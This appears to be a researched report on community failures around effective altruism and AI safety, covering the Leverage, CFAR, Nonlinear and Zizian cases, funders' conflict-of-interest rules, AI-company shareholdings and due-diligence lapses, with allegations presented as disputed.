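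The allegations also concern donors. *Leverage Research*, a critical forum post, alleges that the group obtained "mind-maps" of many of its prospective staff and donors by offering psychological consulting based on its own "Connection Theory". It also alleges that leaders more than once overstated staff growth by more than double in private conversation. A donor who has let a charity map her hopes and fears is badly placed to judge its next request for money. But the post does not show that Leverage used the maps to raise funds, and a donor might give because she found the session useful.

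One former participant gave a different account, saying that people at Leverage were kind and thoughtful and respected the participant's boundaries, and that the intellectual environment was the best they had ever experienced. They said the worst part was the hostility from effective altruists and rationalists, including hate mail. The same person knew of at least two former employees who had seriously bad experiences, and pointed out that Leverage was large and decentralised. Both kinds of account could be accurate, because a member's experience depended heavily on which team they joined and who debugged them.

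Leverage's executive director responded with a letter that expressed sympathy and offered to reimburse former staff of every organisation in the Leverage collaboration for therapy. In April 2022 Leverage published the report of its own, non-independent inquiry into members' experiences, and a paper on "intention research", the work behind some of the strangest stories. By offering to pay for therapy, Leverage came close to admitting that some people had been hurt, but it did not admit to manipulating them.

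Outsiders who tried to write about Leverage made slow progress. One of them sent the organisation a draft history in late 2021, and the emails about it passed 10,000 words in three weeks. He was grateful for the corrections, several of which concerned real mistakes, but he ran out of time and didn't publish the history until much later. A process this long could keep a fair-minded writer from publishing at all.

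### The Center for Applied Rationality

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a charity that runs workshops on clear thinking, including a summer programme for people hoping to do AI-safety research. Its case is the best documented because it published three statements against its own interest, in September and November 2018 and in March 2019.

One case concerns a man who began commenting on LessWrong in 2012 and moved into a rationalist group house in Berkeley two years later. He attended two CFAR workshops and helped at three other events as a volunteer or contractor. In its last statement on the case, CFAR wrote that he had deliberately befriended its staff to raise his standing, and had told several of them that he wanted to take "control of CFAR" one day. The staff took this as an unwanted offer of help. Those who found him manipulative kept him away from some events, but there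 was no rule to keep him out, so he still got into others. Nobody searched for his old writing online, which might have shown that several earlier communities had thrown him out.

In 2017 CFAR let him assist at a camp for high-school students. He invited one of them, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, after persuading a staff member to ask the camp director for permission. By the time other staff stepped in, the student had decided not to go. The student doesn't believe they were harmed. CFAR stopped inviting him to youth programmes but still invited him to other events.

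In January 2018 one of his former partners took allegations of abuse to the Alumni Community Disputes Council, a panel that CFAR had set up the year before. It had three unpaid members, one of them on CFAR's staff. In April the panel recommended against banning him, and CFAR's leaders agreed. To protect privacy, the panel's report left out what he was accused of, so CFAR's leaders decided without knowing that anyone had alleged abuse.

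CFAR later accepted that its leaders should have noticed something wrong anyway. The report repeated the man's favourite stories about himself almost word for word and read largely like a press release for him. The panel had also not researched how such investigations are normally done, and had no policy on contacting an accused person's other former partners to check for a pattern.

Three public posts in September 2018 described the alleged abuse in detail. The panel responded by emailing people in the community, which made matters much worse. According to CFAR's apology that month, the email named the accuser, who had trusted the panel to be discreet. It presented a narrow recommendation about access to events as if it were a verdict on the man. It also wrongly claimed that the panel had known everything in the posts when it decided not to ban him. The original complaint had included most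 of one post, but the other two contained new allegations.

CFAR disbanded the panel and provisionally banned the man. In November it made the ban permanent, said it believed he had committed "both sexual abuse and widespread manipulation", and announced reference checks for staff and volunteers. CFAR has admitted its own failures. Its conclusion about the man comes from people who knew him and had read the complaints, but no court has tested it.

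His defenders still dispute it. Defender (2026), a pseudonymous supporter, writes that he "didn't do anything wrong", then in the next line that he obviously did. Defender also claims that everybody close to the matter accepts the man's version, but that nobody who knows the full story will publicly support it. This is weak evidence compared with CFAR's detailed statements, which are more credible because CFAR had every reason to play down the episode.

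CFAR's September apology did not mention that the man had worked at its events, had friends on its staff or had helped at a camp for teenagers. A LessWrong commenter argued that CFAR must have known all this at the time and had left readers with too mild an impression. A staff member replied that two of the staff had spent hundreds of hours investigating and had tried hard not to manage the organisation's reputation. The final account supports that reply, but anyone who read only the September apology would have thought the panel was the main problem.

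CFAR knew of no serious harm that came directly from his presence at its events, but many people told it that they had met him at one or had trusted him more because he was there. Several staff also felt he had manipulated them into ignoring their own discomfort. These staff taught others to notice mistakes in their thinking, and CFAR concluded that it had relied too much on this skill and too little on procedures that work even when someone has fooled the people running them.

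### Nonlinear

Nonlinear, the small organisation that offered bridging grants after FTX collapsed, disputed the complaints against it. Its founders travelled and lived with their staff in 2021 and 2022. They paid an employee about $1,000 a month in cash and covered her rent, food and travel, a package they valued at roughly $70,000 a year.

Ben Pace, who works at Lightcone Infrastructure, published two former employees' allegations on LessWrong in September 2023. They said that they had been financially dependent on the founders, isolated from other people, and pressed into tasks that were unsafe or well outside their jobs. Pace had interviewed both women at length and spoken to other people who knew the organisation. He told readers at the start of the post that he had looked for negative information about the founders rather than a balanced picture. He talked to the founders for about three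 hours shortly before publishing, but refused their request for another week to gather evidence. They threatened to sue him for libel if he went ahead. He paid each employee $5,000 for coming forward.

Nonlinear published its answer that December, with an appendix of more than a hundred pages. *Nonlinear's evidence debunking false and misleading claims* lists the allegations in a table with a reply beside each. Nonlinear also expresses sympathy for the employees, accepts that they felt bad and offers its own theory of why.

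One employee said the founders asked her to travel with illegal drugs. Nonlinear replies that it was legal medicine from a pharmacy, and that Pace knew this when he published. Both could be partly right, because a medicine sold over the counter in one country may be illegal to bring into another without a prescription. Readers can't tell without knowing which medicine it was and which border she was to cross.

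The dispute about money matters more because it bears on whether she could leave. She said she had been scared to quit because she was running out of money, and that at one point she had €700 in her account. Nonlinear replies that she repeatedly misrepresented how much she had. An independent investigator could probably have checked this in an afternoon with her bank statements. If she had savings elsewhere, a low balance in one account would not prove that she was trapped, though she could still have felt unable to leave.

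The sides also disagree about isolation. The employees said the household left them little contact with anyone else, whereas Nonlinear says it encouraged them to invite friends and family to stay. Both agree that staff with small cash wages lived with their employers, often in countries where they knew nobody else. This was a bad idea even if Nonlinear is right about every disputed incident, because an employee who fell out with her boss couldn't get away by going home.

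The claims of mistreatment and Nonlinear's charge that the employees and Pace misled the public all remain allegations. They are separate from the question of whether a public exposé is a sound way to investigate such complaints.

### The Zizians

The Zizians' cases are in the criminal courts of several states, while the people involved in the other three cases argued in blog posts. Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for followers of Jack LaSota, a computer scientist who blogged as "Ziz". *Woman with ties to a cultlike group to appear in court*, a 2025 Associated Press story, describes them as mostly computer scientists who met online, shared anarchist beliefs and became increasingly violent. They also hold radical views on veganism, gender identity and AI. Open Vallejo's *Suspects in killings of Vallejo witness, Vermont Border Patrol agent connected* describes two of the defendants as apparent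 followers of a "vegan Sith" ideology, named after the villains of *Star Wars*.

LaSota came to the Bay Area to work on the dangers of AI and attended CFAR events, but then turned against the organisations she had hoped to help. In November 2019, she and three others, wearing masks and robes, blocked the way to a CFAR reunion at a camp, and police arrested them. Authorities allege that she later faked her death to avoid the charges. By the time of the killings, the group had been at odds with the rationalist movement for years.

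| When and where | Who died | Latest known state of the case |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, Vallejo, California | A member of the group, shot by her landlord during an alleged attack on him | Two other tenants face charges. The court has postponed their trial several times, and one defendant's lawyer says his client is not guilty |
| 31 December 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | A couple, shot at home | Prosecutors charged their daughter with murder in June 2026. She denies any part in it |
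| 17 January 2025, Vallejo | The same landlord, stabbed | A man aged 22 at the time faces a murder charge and possibly the death penalty |
| 20 January 2025, Coventry, Vermont | A Border Patrol agent and a member of the group, in a shootout at a traffic stop | The driver has pleaded not guilty to murder and could face the death penalty |

The two attacks in Vallejo were on the same landlord. Courthouse News (2025) reports that his tenants were living in converted trucks on his land and faced eviction. They allegedly attacked him, leaving him with a shattered skull and a sword through his torso, but he survived and was due to testify against them. According to prosecutors cited in Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025), his killer lay in wait to stop him from testifying. The man accused of fatally stabbing him had applied for a marriage licence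 with the driver in the Vermont case about ten weeks earlier.

In Pennsylvania, prosecutors are less certain about who did what. According to *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (Ramer, 2026), they say that at least two people entered the house and that the daughter either fired or was "certainly aligned with those who did". She has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself. She is also accused of supplying the gun that killed the agent in Vermont.

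The Vermont case has made little progress. The Justice Department has given notice that it will seek the death penalty, which makes preparation much longer. In July 2026 the defence said there were reasons to doubt the accuracy and candour of the officers' accounts (Keays 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). At a hearing on 28 September, the first in over a year, the judge complained about the slow exchange of evidence. She set another hearing for 23 November and said she would keep supervising the process (Keays 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

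Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. Police arrested her in Maryland in February 2025, along with the daughter in the Pennsylvania case and another man, after a landowner complained about people living in trucks on his property. All three face state charges of trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs. LaSota also faces a federal charge of having a gun while a fugitive. She has asked the court to dismiss that charge, arguing that it violates her right to bear arms (WHYY, *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, 2026). A judge ordered an evaluation of her mental competence earlier in 2026. In November she was preparing to represent herself (Fenton, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, 2026).

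LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the word "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. The trials may not resolve this, because to convict the driver in Vermont, prosecutors have to prove what the driver did at the roadside, not who influenced her beliefs. Defence lawyers might raise LaSota's influence when asking a jury to spare a client's life, but a defendant who still admires LaSota may forbid it. For now, the public evidence that LaSota manipulated anyone consists mostly of her blog and the recollections of people who disliked the group.

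### The methods, and what research says about them

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton wrote the classic study of coercive groups, *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). He interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people who had gone through political re-education in Communist China. He described eight features of such programmes, including control of whom people can talk to, compulsory confession and a private jargon that discourages further thought. The comparison with Leverage, a Californian non-profit, is loose because Lifton's subjects were mostly prisoners or students under a dictatorship, while Leverage did not physically confine its members.

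Low pay can make it hard for an employee to leave housing her employer provides. If she earns $1,000 a month in cash and needs $4,000 for a deposit and the first month's rent, she must save every dollar for four months before she can move out. If her employer also holds her visa or her plane ticket, she needs longer. Many start-ups house their staff without mistreating anyone, and offering a cheap room can be a kindness.

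Isolation makes it harder for members to check what their group tells them. It was most extreme among the Zizians, some of whom lived in trucks and had broken with their families. The mother killed in Pennsylvania had texted her daughter a few hours earlier to apologise for the rift between them, and got no answer. Her message doesn't show that the group caused the rift, since people become estranged from their parents for many reasons. Leverage's secrecy agreement could have isolated members more subtly, by keeping them from describing their work to friends and asking whether it sounded normal.

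Like people in every technical field, rationalists have a private vocabulary, and they are fonder of theirs than most. It becomes harmful when a member can't make a complaint in ordinary words. For example, if she says that her manager is bullying her and he answers that she needs debugging, he is treating her complaint as a fault in her. Lifton called this kind of practice "loading the language". The accounts of Leverage fit his description fairly well, and his description of confession even better. Little in the Nonlinear dispute resembles either.

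The warning sign of a manipulative group is the claim that only the group or its leader can prevent AI from destroying humanity. Someone who accepts this claim will see resigning as a kind of desertion, and may put up with treatment she would not accept from any other employer. The broader claim that a group's work is important to saving the world doesn't distinguish a manipulative group from an ordinary laboratory, because it is common in much of the AI-safety community. Most people who believe that AI may destroy humanity still take weekends off and change jobs when they like.

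Sleep deprivation has the best experimental evidence of any method, but the weakest support in these cases. In a 2016 experiment, Steven Frenda and colleagues asked 88 students to sign a statement falsely saying they had pressed a forbidden computer key. At the first request, 18% of those who had slept signed, compared with 50% of those who had stayed awake all night. Critics have alleged that members of LaSota's circle tried to rest one half of the brain at a time and became severely sleep-deprived. If so, this may have made them more suggestible. But falsely confessing to pressing a key is very different from joining in a murder, and sleep loss is not a major factor in the other three disputes.

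Research also gives reasons to doubt the popular idea of brainwashing. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than a thousand people who attended residential workshops of the Unification Church (the "Moonies") in London in 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did had left of their own accord within two years. People resist pressure more often than horror stories suggest, as Leverage's contented alumni may also show. But a method that works on one newcomer in ten can still badly harm that person. A friend also talked some of CFAR's staff out of their misgivings, although they were neither newcomers nor cut off from the world.

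### Four cases among thousands of people

Almost none of the thousands of people who attend EA conferences, post on LessWrong or work on AI safety have ever belonged to any of these groups. Leverage had a few dozen members, Nonlinear's dispute concerns two employees, and the Zizians number perhaps a dozen. The cases are also famous because they went badly. Nobody has counted the shared houses and small charities where everyone got along, so nobody can calculate how often such groups become manipulative, or whether they do so more often than churches, theatre companies or technology start-ups.

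The cases are not fully independent either. Leverage, CFAR and LaSota's circle all developed in the same part of California at about the same time, among people who often knew each other. Readers may learn something from them about that scene in the 2010s, but very little about a researcher in London or Singapore who joined the field last year. It would be especially unfair to judge the community by the Zizians, who broke with it years before most of the killings and had treated some of its institutions as enemies.

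Defenders of the community are right about all this, but the known cases can't support the further claim they sometimes make, that the problem must be rare. CFAR's panel received a complaint of abuse and sent the leadership a report that didn't mention it. The wider community learned of the allegations only because people published them. Leverage's members signed agreements that discouraged them from talking. People who depend on their employer for a home, or hope to work in the same small field again, have good reason to say nothing. There are probably more than four such cases, but nobody knows how many.

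## What do conflict-of-interest rules require, and where do they stop?

Grantmakers can find it hard to be frank about an applicant who is a friend, former colleague or housemate, and employees can find it hard to be frank about a boss they live with. A conflict of interest doesn't imply wrongdoing. A grantmaker may judge her housemate's project fairly, but nobody, including her, can be sure of it. Conflict-of-interest rules are useful because they apply without proof of bad faith.

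### Four tools

Suppose the housemate applies for $150,000 to study how AI models deceive people. The simplest tool is disclosure. The grantmaker tells her colleagues that she lives with the applicant, and they can discount her praise. But she still argues for the grant, and her colleagues have to guess how much to discount, which people do badly. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the guesses were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who kept it secret, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

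Recusal takes away the grantmaker's vote, but her colleagues may still wonder how she will react if they turn her housemate down. It can also exclude the person who knows most about the applicant, including his faults. An independent decision-maker can remove the colleagues' concern, provided that he has no ties of his own and doesn't report to her. A funder can also ban grants to housemates altogether, which is easy to enforce but excludes some good projects and gives grantmakers a reason to hide the relationship. All these rules depend on somebody knowing about the tie, so they work much better against favouritism among honest people than against people who lie.

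In *COI policies for grantmakers* (2023), Julia Wise of CEA's Community Health team said she thought ordinary workplace policies were a poor fit for someone whose whole social circle sees her as a source of money. Those policies cover cases such as a manager who gives a contract to her brother's company. Wise wanted the rules for grantmakers to cover volunteers and regrantors too, and possibly people whom funders regularly ask for opinions.

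Wise's list of ties to consider includes debts, rival projects, long online arguments and cases where saying no would feel awkward. She suggested that a grantmaker who is an applicant's friend or housemate should disclose the tie but need not withdraw, while one with a closer tie could supply information without taking part in the decision. She also advised grantmakers not to date people they had funded, and to tell anyone with whom they had a serious conflict that someone else would decide on that person's future applications. Otherwise, people might start or stay in a relationship for the sake of a grant.

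Nobody had to follow this advice. It came from a reform project that took about two person-months of work, most of it by Wise, according to *Project on organizational reforms in EA* (2023).

### What four funders require

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* is the most detailed of the four. Each person who investigates grants keeps a list of relevant relationships and financial interests, and updates it at least once a year. The legal team recommends how to handle a conflict, which may mean telling the other approvers about it, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the grant. Staff need advance permission for any outside payment and must disclose gifts worth more than $50. Coefficient Giving promises never to penalise anyone for disclosing too much.

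The public sees much less. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, used to publish its staff's relationships with grantees alongside its grants. In August 2017 it generally stopped doing this and removed most of the old disclosures, partly to protect people's privacy, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. Grant approvers still consider these relationships before every grant. But under Coefficient's faster procedure, a single approver may be the only colleague, apart from the lawyers and managers, who considers a staff member's friendship with a grantee.

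The Long-Term Future Fund is closing after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, according to its parent organisation, EA Funds. Under a working version of the fund's conflict-of-interest policy, a fund manager with a conflict was to tell the chair, but did not have to say what kind of relationship it was. By default, the manager then stayed out of the discussion and the vote, and gave up access to the evaluation document so that colleagues could write freely. The fund could make an exception if nobody else was competent to judge. The policy's example was an AI-safety applicant who lived with the only available expert.

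A related rule stopped fund managers from proposing grants to an organisation that had employed them in the past year or that employed their partner. They also had to stay out of the decision, unless they wanted to argue against the grant. This exception addressed favouritism but would have allowed a manager who had left the organisation after a quarrel to oppose its grant out of resentment.

The fund's closure also raised conflicts of interest. Its managers decided to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money, about $2.8 million, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that one of them had just started. The platform waived its usual 5% fee to avoid any appearance of a conflict. A reader of *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* approved but thought it a bigger problem that many recipients would probably be friends and former colleagues of the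 people choosing them. The rest of the money, about $0.9 million, went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which the LTFF's outgoing head will advise. The managers disclosed all this, so donors could at least object.

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), assessors called recommenders declare their conflicts of interest and vote on one another's. A recommender with a conflict may answer questions about the applicant, but otherwise stays out of the discussion and can't direct money to the applicant. A repeat recommender says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the core of the process has stayed the same since 2021. Recusal hurts an applicant less here than under majority voting, because one enthusiastic recommender is enough to get the applicant funded.

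The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lets outsiders check one case. Two of the six recommenders on the main track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit. The institute received a recommendation of about $1.6 million. Only $46,000 of that came from the main track, and the rest came from a separate group of three recommenders. The rule would tend to produce this pattern, though the other main-track recommenders may just have been less keen on the institute. Readers can make this comparison only because both men agreed to be named, which three of the twelve recommenders that year did not.

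SFF's partner company added another group of judges in 2026. It asked nine organisations that it had worked with or recommended for funding to comment on 30–35 proposed grants, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). Only four agreed to be identified. Two of them, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, had been recommended for $919,000 and $777,000 in the 2025 round. The panel's opinions are not binding, and asking people who know the field is sensible. But the organisations may be competing with the applicants for money, which is one of the ties on Wise's list, and the company doesn't tell applicants who opposed them.

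Manifund publishes the regrantor's name, the recipient, the amount and the reasons for every grant. It lets regrantors fund their own projects, although it examines those grants more closely and can veto any grant before paying. Readers can't tell from the published details whether a regrantor and a recipient have a personal connection, such as sharing a flat.

| Funder | Which ties count | Who must be told | What the public sees | After a breach |
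|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Family, partners, close friends, past employers, mentors, financial interests | Legal team, manager and other approvers | The rules, but seldom the ties behind a grant | Possibly a performance issue |
| Long-Term Future Fund (closing) | Any tie that could seriously bias a decision, such as romance, close friendship or a shared home | The fund's chair | Most grants, with no duty to publish conflicts | A warning, or in severe cases removal and return of the money |
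| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Those that recommenders declare and their colleagues vote to treat as conflicts | The other recommenders | Amounts, and the names of recommenders who agree | No published penalty |
| Manifund | No published list, but extra scrutiny of regrantors' own projects | Manifund's staff, who review each grant | Regrantor, recipient, amount and reasons | A veto before payment, but no published penalty |

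Coefficient has the best internal rules, and Manifund is the most open. A funder could combine the two by publishing, beside each grant, whether anyone declared a conflict and what the funder did about it. It wouldn't have to publish private details, such as the fact that the conflict was a romantic relationship.

### Effective Ventures after FTX

The Charity Commission had criticised Effective Ventures' British charity for not training people to recognise conflicts. After FTX collapsed, both Effective Ventures charities introduced formal reporting of conflicts for board members and chief executives, with procedures to keep the reports up to date. Board candidates also had to fill in a declaration, with prompts about ties they might have overlooked.

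The reform didn't remove every conflict. Zachary Robinson ran both EV's American charity and CEA, which was about to separate from that charity. He thought different people should ideally hold the two jobs, but a long search had not found a suitable replacement. He therefore disclosed conflicts to the board and stayed out of decisions where necessary, including some about CEA's separation.

Recusal is also difficult on a small board. EV's British board had shrunk to three members by late 2024, so two recusals would have left one trustee to decide alone. Some trustees had left earlier, partly because they could contribute little while recused from all FTX-related business, which made up most of the boards' discussions.

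### Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. The grant write-up disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

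Open Philanthropy went ahead because it expected to gain more from the partnership than from the research its money would fund. OpenAI was already one of the leading laboratories and had announced $1 billion in pledges. With a seat on the board, Open Philanthropy could hope to influence how OpenAI handled safety and who would control its technology. Open Philanthropy's money turned out to matter more than the pledges suggested, making up more than a fifth of the donations OpenAI received up to 2020.

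The disclosure was unusually frank, and five months later Open Philanthropy stopped routinely publishing such ties. But disclosure was the weakest remedy available, and Karnofsky took the board seat himself. Staff who reported to him could not easily overrule him. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who provided the money, could have refused, but they had set up Open Philanthropy so they could rely on its advice.

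The board seat also gave Karnofsky a second set of duties. As a director he owed loyalty to OpenAI, but as a funder he had to be willing to stop funding it. In the comments on Wise's advice, one person argued that such seats are normal outside EA and give a funder some control, much as shares would. Another replied that the danger arises when a grantmaker already sits on the applicant's board when the application arrives. Both accepted the kind of seat Karnofsky held. His difficulty was that he had close personal ties to OpenAI's staff before the funder got its seat.

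These ties grew closer in 2018, when Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, joined OpenAI, which he helped to oversee as a board member. He left the board in 2021, after she and her brother had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, a competitor.

Critics argue that the grant gave money and respectability to a company that went on to speed up the race towards AGI. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have grown anyway with Microsoft's money, and that a safety-minded director was better than none. In November 2023, the directors who fired Sam Altman lost to the staff and investors within days, which is evidence against the hope that a board seat would bring lasting influence. But Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier, and nobody can know how OpenAI's early years would have gone without him.

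The ties to OpenAI matter because they made it especially hard for Karnofsky to conclude that his future brother-in-law's employer was dangerous and should get nothing. Someone without those ties could still have made the same bet and been just as wrong. Coefficient's current policy would at least give its lawyers a chance to require an independent reviewer. It also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and suggests that they attend as observers, who can speak but not vote.

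### Donors who own shares in AI companies

The largest conflict of interest today involves shares in AI companies. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, long the field's two biggest individual donors, both invested early in Anthropic. Moskovitz has since moved his shares to his charity. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 also lets its employees start turning shares into donations, subject to any limits on when they can sell, and OpenAI plans to list too.

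Most conflict-of-interest rules mainly cover a grantmaker's ties to applicants, so they can miss her financial stake in what a grant would achieve. For example, an Anthropic employee with $5 million of its shares might choose between two strangers. One wants $200,000 to study how models represent ideas internally, and the other wants it to campaign for a law that would delay new models. She has no tie to either, but if the law would cut Anthropic's value by 2%, funding the campaign could cost her $100,000. She may sincerely think the research is better, and she may be right. She could also fund her employer's critics to prove her independence.

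This example is close to current practice. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* says that many of Manifund's best regrantors have been employees of AI companies, and invites them to fund part of their own grantmaking budgets now that they can sell shares. In 2023, a group of regrantors that included Anthropic staff gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their users. Apollo has since tested models for both Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The gift was public and came after about $2 million from other funders, so it probably bought no favours. Still, a company's employees should not choose who examines its products.

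METR's work is evidence that a group can still criticize a company its funder has invested in. In 2025, SFF recommended that Tallinn give METR up to $548,000, most of it conditional on matching donations. The following year, METR publicly concluded that Anthropic, in which Tallinn had invested, had understated how fast AI was accelerating its research. But we can't tell from one critical report what other grantees decided not to investigate. A charity that hopes for a gift from Anthropic's staff might drop an awkward project before anyone outside hears of it.

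People who advise donors also have a financial stake. Evaluators on the new platform receive 2% of any funding directed through them, according to *Lightcone Commons*, with lower rates for very large funders. At the full rate, an evaluator trusted with $5 million earns $100,000. This gives her a reason to please the donors who decide how much to entrust to her, though not to favour particular applicants, since the fee is the same whichever projects she chooses. If those donors are mostly shareholders in AI companies, she may hesitate to recommend the companies' fiercest critics.

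Coefficient forbids its staff from trading shares on a restricted list or trading on confidential information. This stops a grantmaker from profiting on what a grantee tells her. She may still own shares she bought earlier, though, and a ban on trading can even prevent her from selling them. A staff policy also doesn't bind the donors.

Donors can reduce the conflict by giving their shares to a charity, as Moskovitz did, and the charity can then sell them and buy a broad mix of investments. A charity that sells may miss later gains, as FTX's bankruptcy estate did when the price of its Anthropic shares kept rising after the sale, but one that keeps the shares still has a financial stake in the company.

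Banning AI-company shareholders from funding safety work would shut out much of the new money. It seems reasonable, though, to ban them from picking or paying the people who assess a company they hold shares in. People who own no AI shares could run a pooled fund that pays the assessors instead, and the fund should publish its donors' holdings. Readers need to know about such ties before they rely on an assessment, just as the FrontierMath contributors needed to know about OpenAI's involvement. The fund's managers would still want next year's donations. Stan rightly raises this problem about scrutiny that depends on the companies' share prices.

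### Does the field fund its friends?

Jacobin makes the harshest version of the charge, describing effective altruism as an insular subculture that has put "a playground and safety net" for a privileged few ahead of its founding principles, with AI-safety grants spreading money around a self-selecting community of researchers and activists. The magazine supports this mainly with Coefficient's funding totals for different causes. AI safety does get a lot of money, and most of it will naturally go to people who work on AI safety, but the totals can't show whether grantmakers favored friends over stronger applicants.

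Funders reply that in a small field, the people who know most about a project usually know its founders. Open Philanthropy's disclosure policy argues that refusing every applicant with a personal connection would mean missing some of its best opportunities. Similarly, the LTFF's *Request for Feedback*, a draft policy from 2020, limited recusals because the managers knew so many applicants, and relied on open disclosure instead.

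Manifund offers some evidence that inside knowledge is valuable. In August 2023 four regrantors gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with another, Resolution. Coefficient gave the merged group $160 million, its largest AI-safety grant. Manifund calculates that its early stake would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all its regranting.

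This calculation treats Coefficient's approval as proof of success. Coefficient's grantmakers may well be right about the research, but they belong to the same small community as Manifund's regrantors. If the community overrates certain people, its members will keep agreeing about them. Results that outsiders can check, such as a tool that unconnected laboratories adopt, would be better evidence. Manifund has some results of this kind too. Its regrantors gave Neuronpedia its first $2,500, and both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have used the project's tools for examining the inside of AI models.

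Wise's advice distinguishes between asking an applicant's friend what she knows and letting her decide on the application, which her inside knowledge does less to justify. The argument that the field is too small to avoid conflicts also gets weaker as the field grows. The LTFF had few fellow funders when it began in 2017, but its managers now describe several with large grant programmes in technical safety, policy and training. Although experienced grantmakers remain scarce, one who shares a house with an applicant can now more easily hand the decision to someone competent who doesn't know the applicant.

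The funders' files probably contain better evidence. Coefficient's investigators have to declare their ties before each grant, so Coefficient could compare how often applicants with and without ties succeed. It could also ask outside experts to rate a sample of the funded projects without knowing which applicants had ties. It could publish the totals without naming anyone.

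## What checks are made on donors, applicants and staff?

Conflict-of-interest rules rely on people to declare their own ties. To catch someone who hides information, an organisation has to make its own checks, such as researching a donor's past, phoning an applicant's former boss or having a second person read the bank statements. Effective Ventures (EV) introduced many such checks after FTX collapsed. Other groups have lost money or credibility because they lacked much simpler ones.

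### Four smaller failures

In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The figure comes from tax filings that a LessWrong user reviewed in *SIAI* (2011). The loss was serious because the institute had less than a year's expenses in reserve. Supporters understood that the thief was a contractor whose job required access to the accounts. By 2012 the institute had won court judgments for the return of much of the money.

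Nobody else had been watching the bank accounts closely enough to notice. The next executive director admitted that the institute had ignored its accountant's recommendations, and that the remedies were all in a beginner's guide to running a charity. The institute merged its accounts and had three or four people check them regularly, which cost almost nothing. It still had no outside audit, because it first needed to pay a bookkeeper to put its records in order.

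The institute told its donors about the theft. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, someone who took part in the decision wrote that the board had expected donors to punish it for reporting the theft, but went ahead partly because people who embezzle from charities often move through several before one is willing to prosecute. Another charity's reference check won't reveal a theft that the previous victim kept quiet about.

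*Concerns with Intentional Insights* (Kaufman, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) showed that people paid by Intentional Insights, a small charity that promoted effective altruism, had praised its work on its blog, the EA Forum, LessWrong and Amazon without disclosing the payment. The charity also listed Giving What We Can as an active partner five months after that organisation's director had asked it to stop claiming her support. In a document for donors, its founder wrote that his articles for another charity regularly reached more than 5,000 readers, at least 12% of whom donated, which would mean about 600 donations per article. The other charity counted roughly 3,000 visitors and two or three donations from all his articles combined.

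The founder replied that the contractors were sincere supporters who had used their real names and commented in their own time. But he expected them to volunteer at least two hours for every hour he paid for, so "their own time" is a weak defence. The 12% came from a reference letter by a former employee of the other charity, so he may have believed it. He conceded that he had not been fully forthcoming when he denied asking supporters to vote for his posts, and he later removed the names of CEA and Giving What We Can from his documents. Kaufman and colleagues also listed accusations against him that had turned out to be wrong. For example, his Twitter following had seemed to grow suspiciously smoothly, probably because the tracking software had filled in missing days.

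A prospective donor could have tested the main claims by emailing the two charities. Instead, volunteers spent hundreds of hours compiling evidence, according to *Setting Community Norms and Values* (MacAskill, 2016). The 2016 post announced that CEA would have nothing more to do with Intentional Insights. It also mentioned other cases, including someone who had used EA's name to collect "donations" for a company that could not become a non-profit.

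The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons, nearly funded a foundation linked to Nya Dagbladet, a far-right Swedish online newspaper. FLI sent the foundation a letter of intent in 2022. Expo, a Swedish magazine that investigates the far right, calls the newspaper "pro-nazi". Expo reported that the letter promised $100,000 once the foundation had registered, and that FLI's president, Max Tegmark, had signed it.

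The Future of Life Institute (FLI) withdrew from the grant in November 2022, a month before Expo first contacted it, and never paid anything. FLI explained in its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) that the newspaper had played down its extremism and that staff had at first taken it for a right-of-centre critic of the establishment. They later found that it had endorsed "ethnopluralism", a far-right doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. Tegmark's brother had written for the newspaper. According to FLI, he was not paid for this, stood to gain nothing from the grant, and was shocked to learn of the extremism.

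FLI's process had seven steps. It received a proposal, vetted it, decided to fund it, told the applicant, investigated further, offered a contract and finally paid. FLI told this applicant in August that it would fund the proposal, then rejected it after investigating further. FLI argued that its due diligence had worked, "but not as early as it should have". That is fair, but the main mistake was the order of the steps, because FLI promised the grant in a letter signed by its president before it had finished checking. One critic noted that the letter described the grant as approved and did not mention further checks. FLI now asks for more information about an unfamiliar organisation's staff and history before a proposal can advance.

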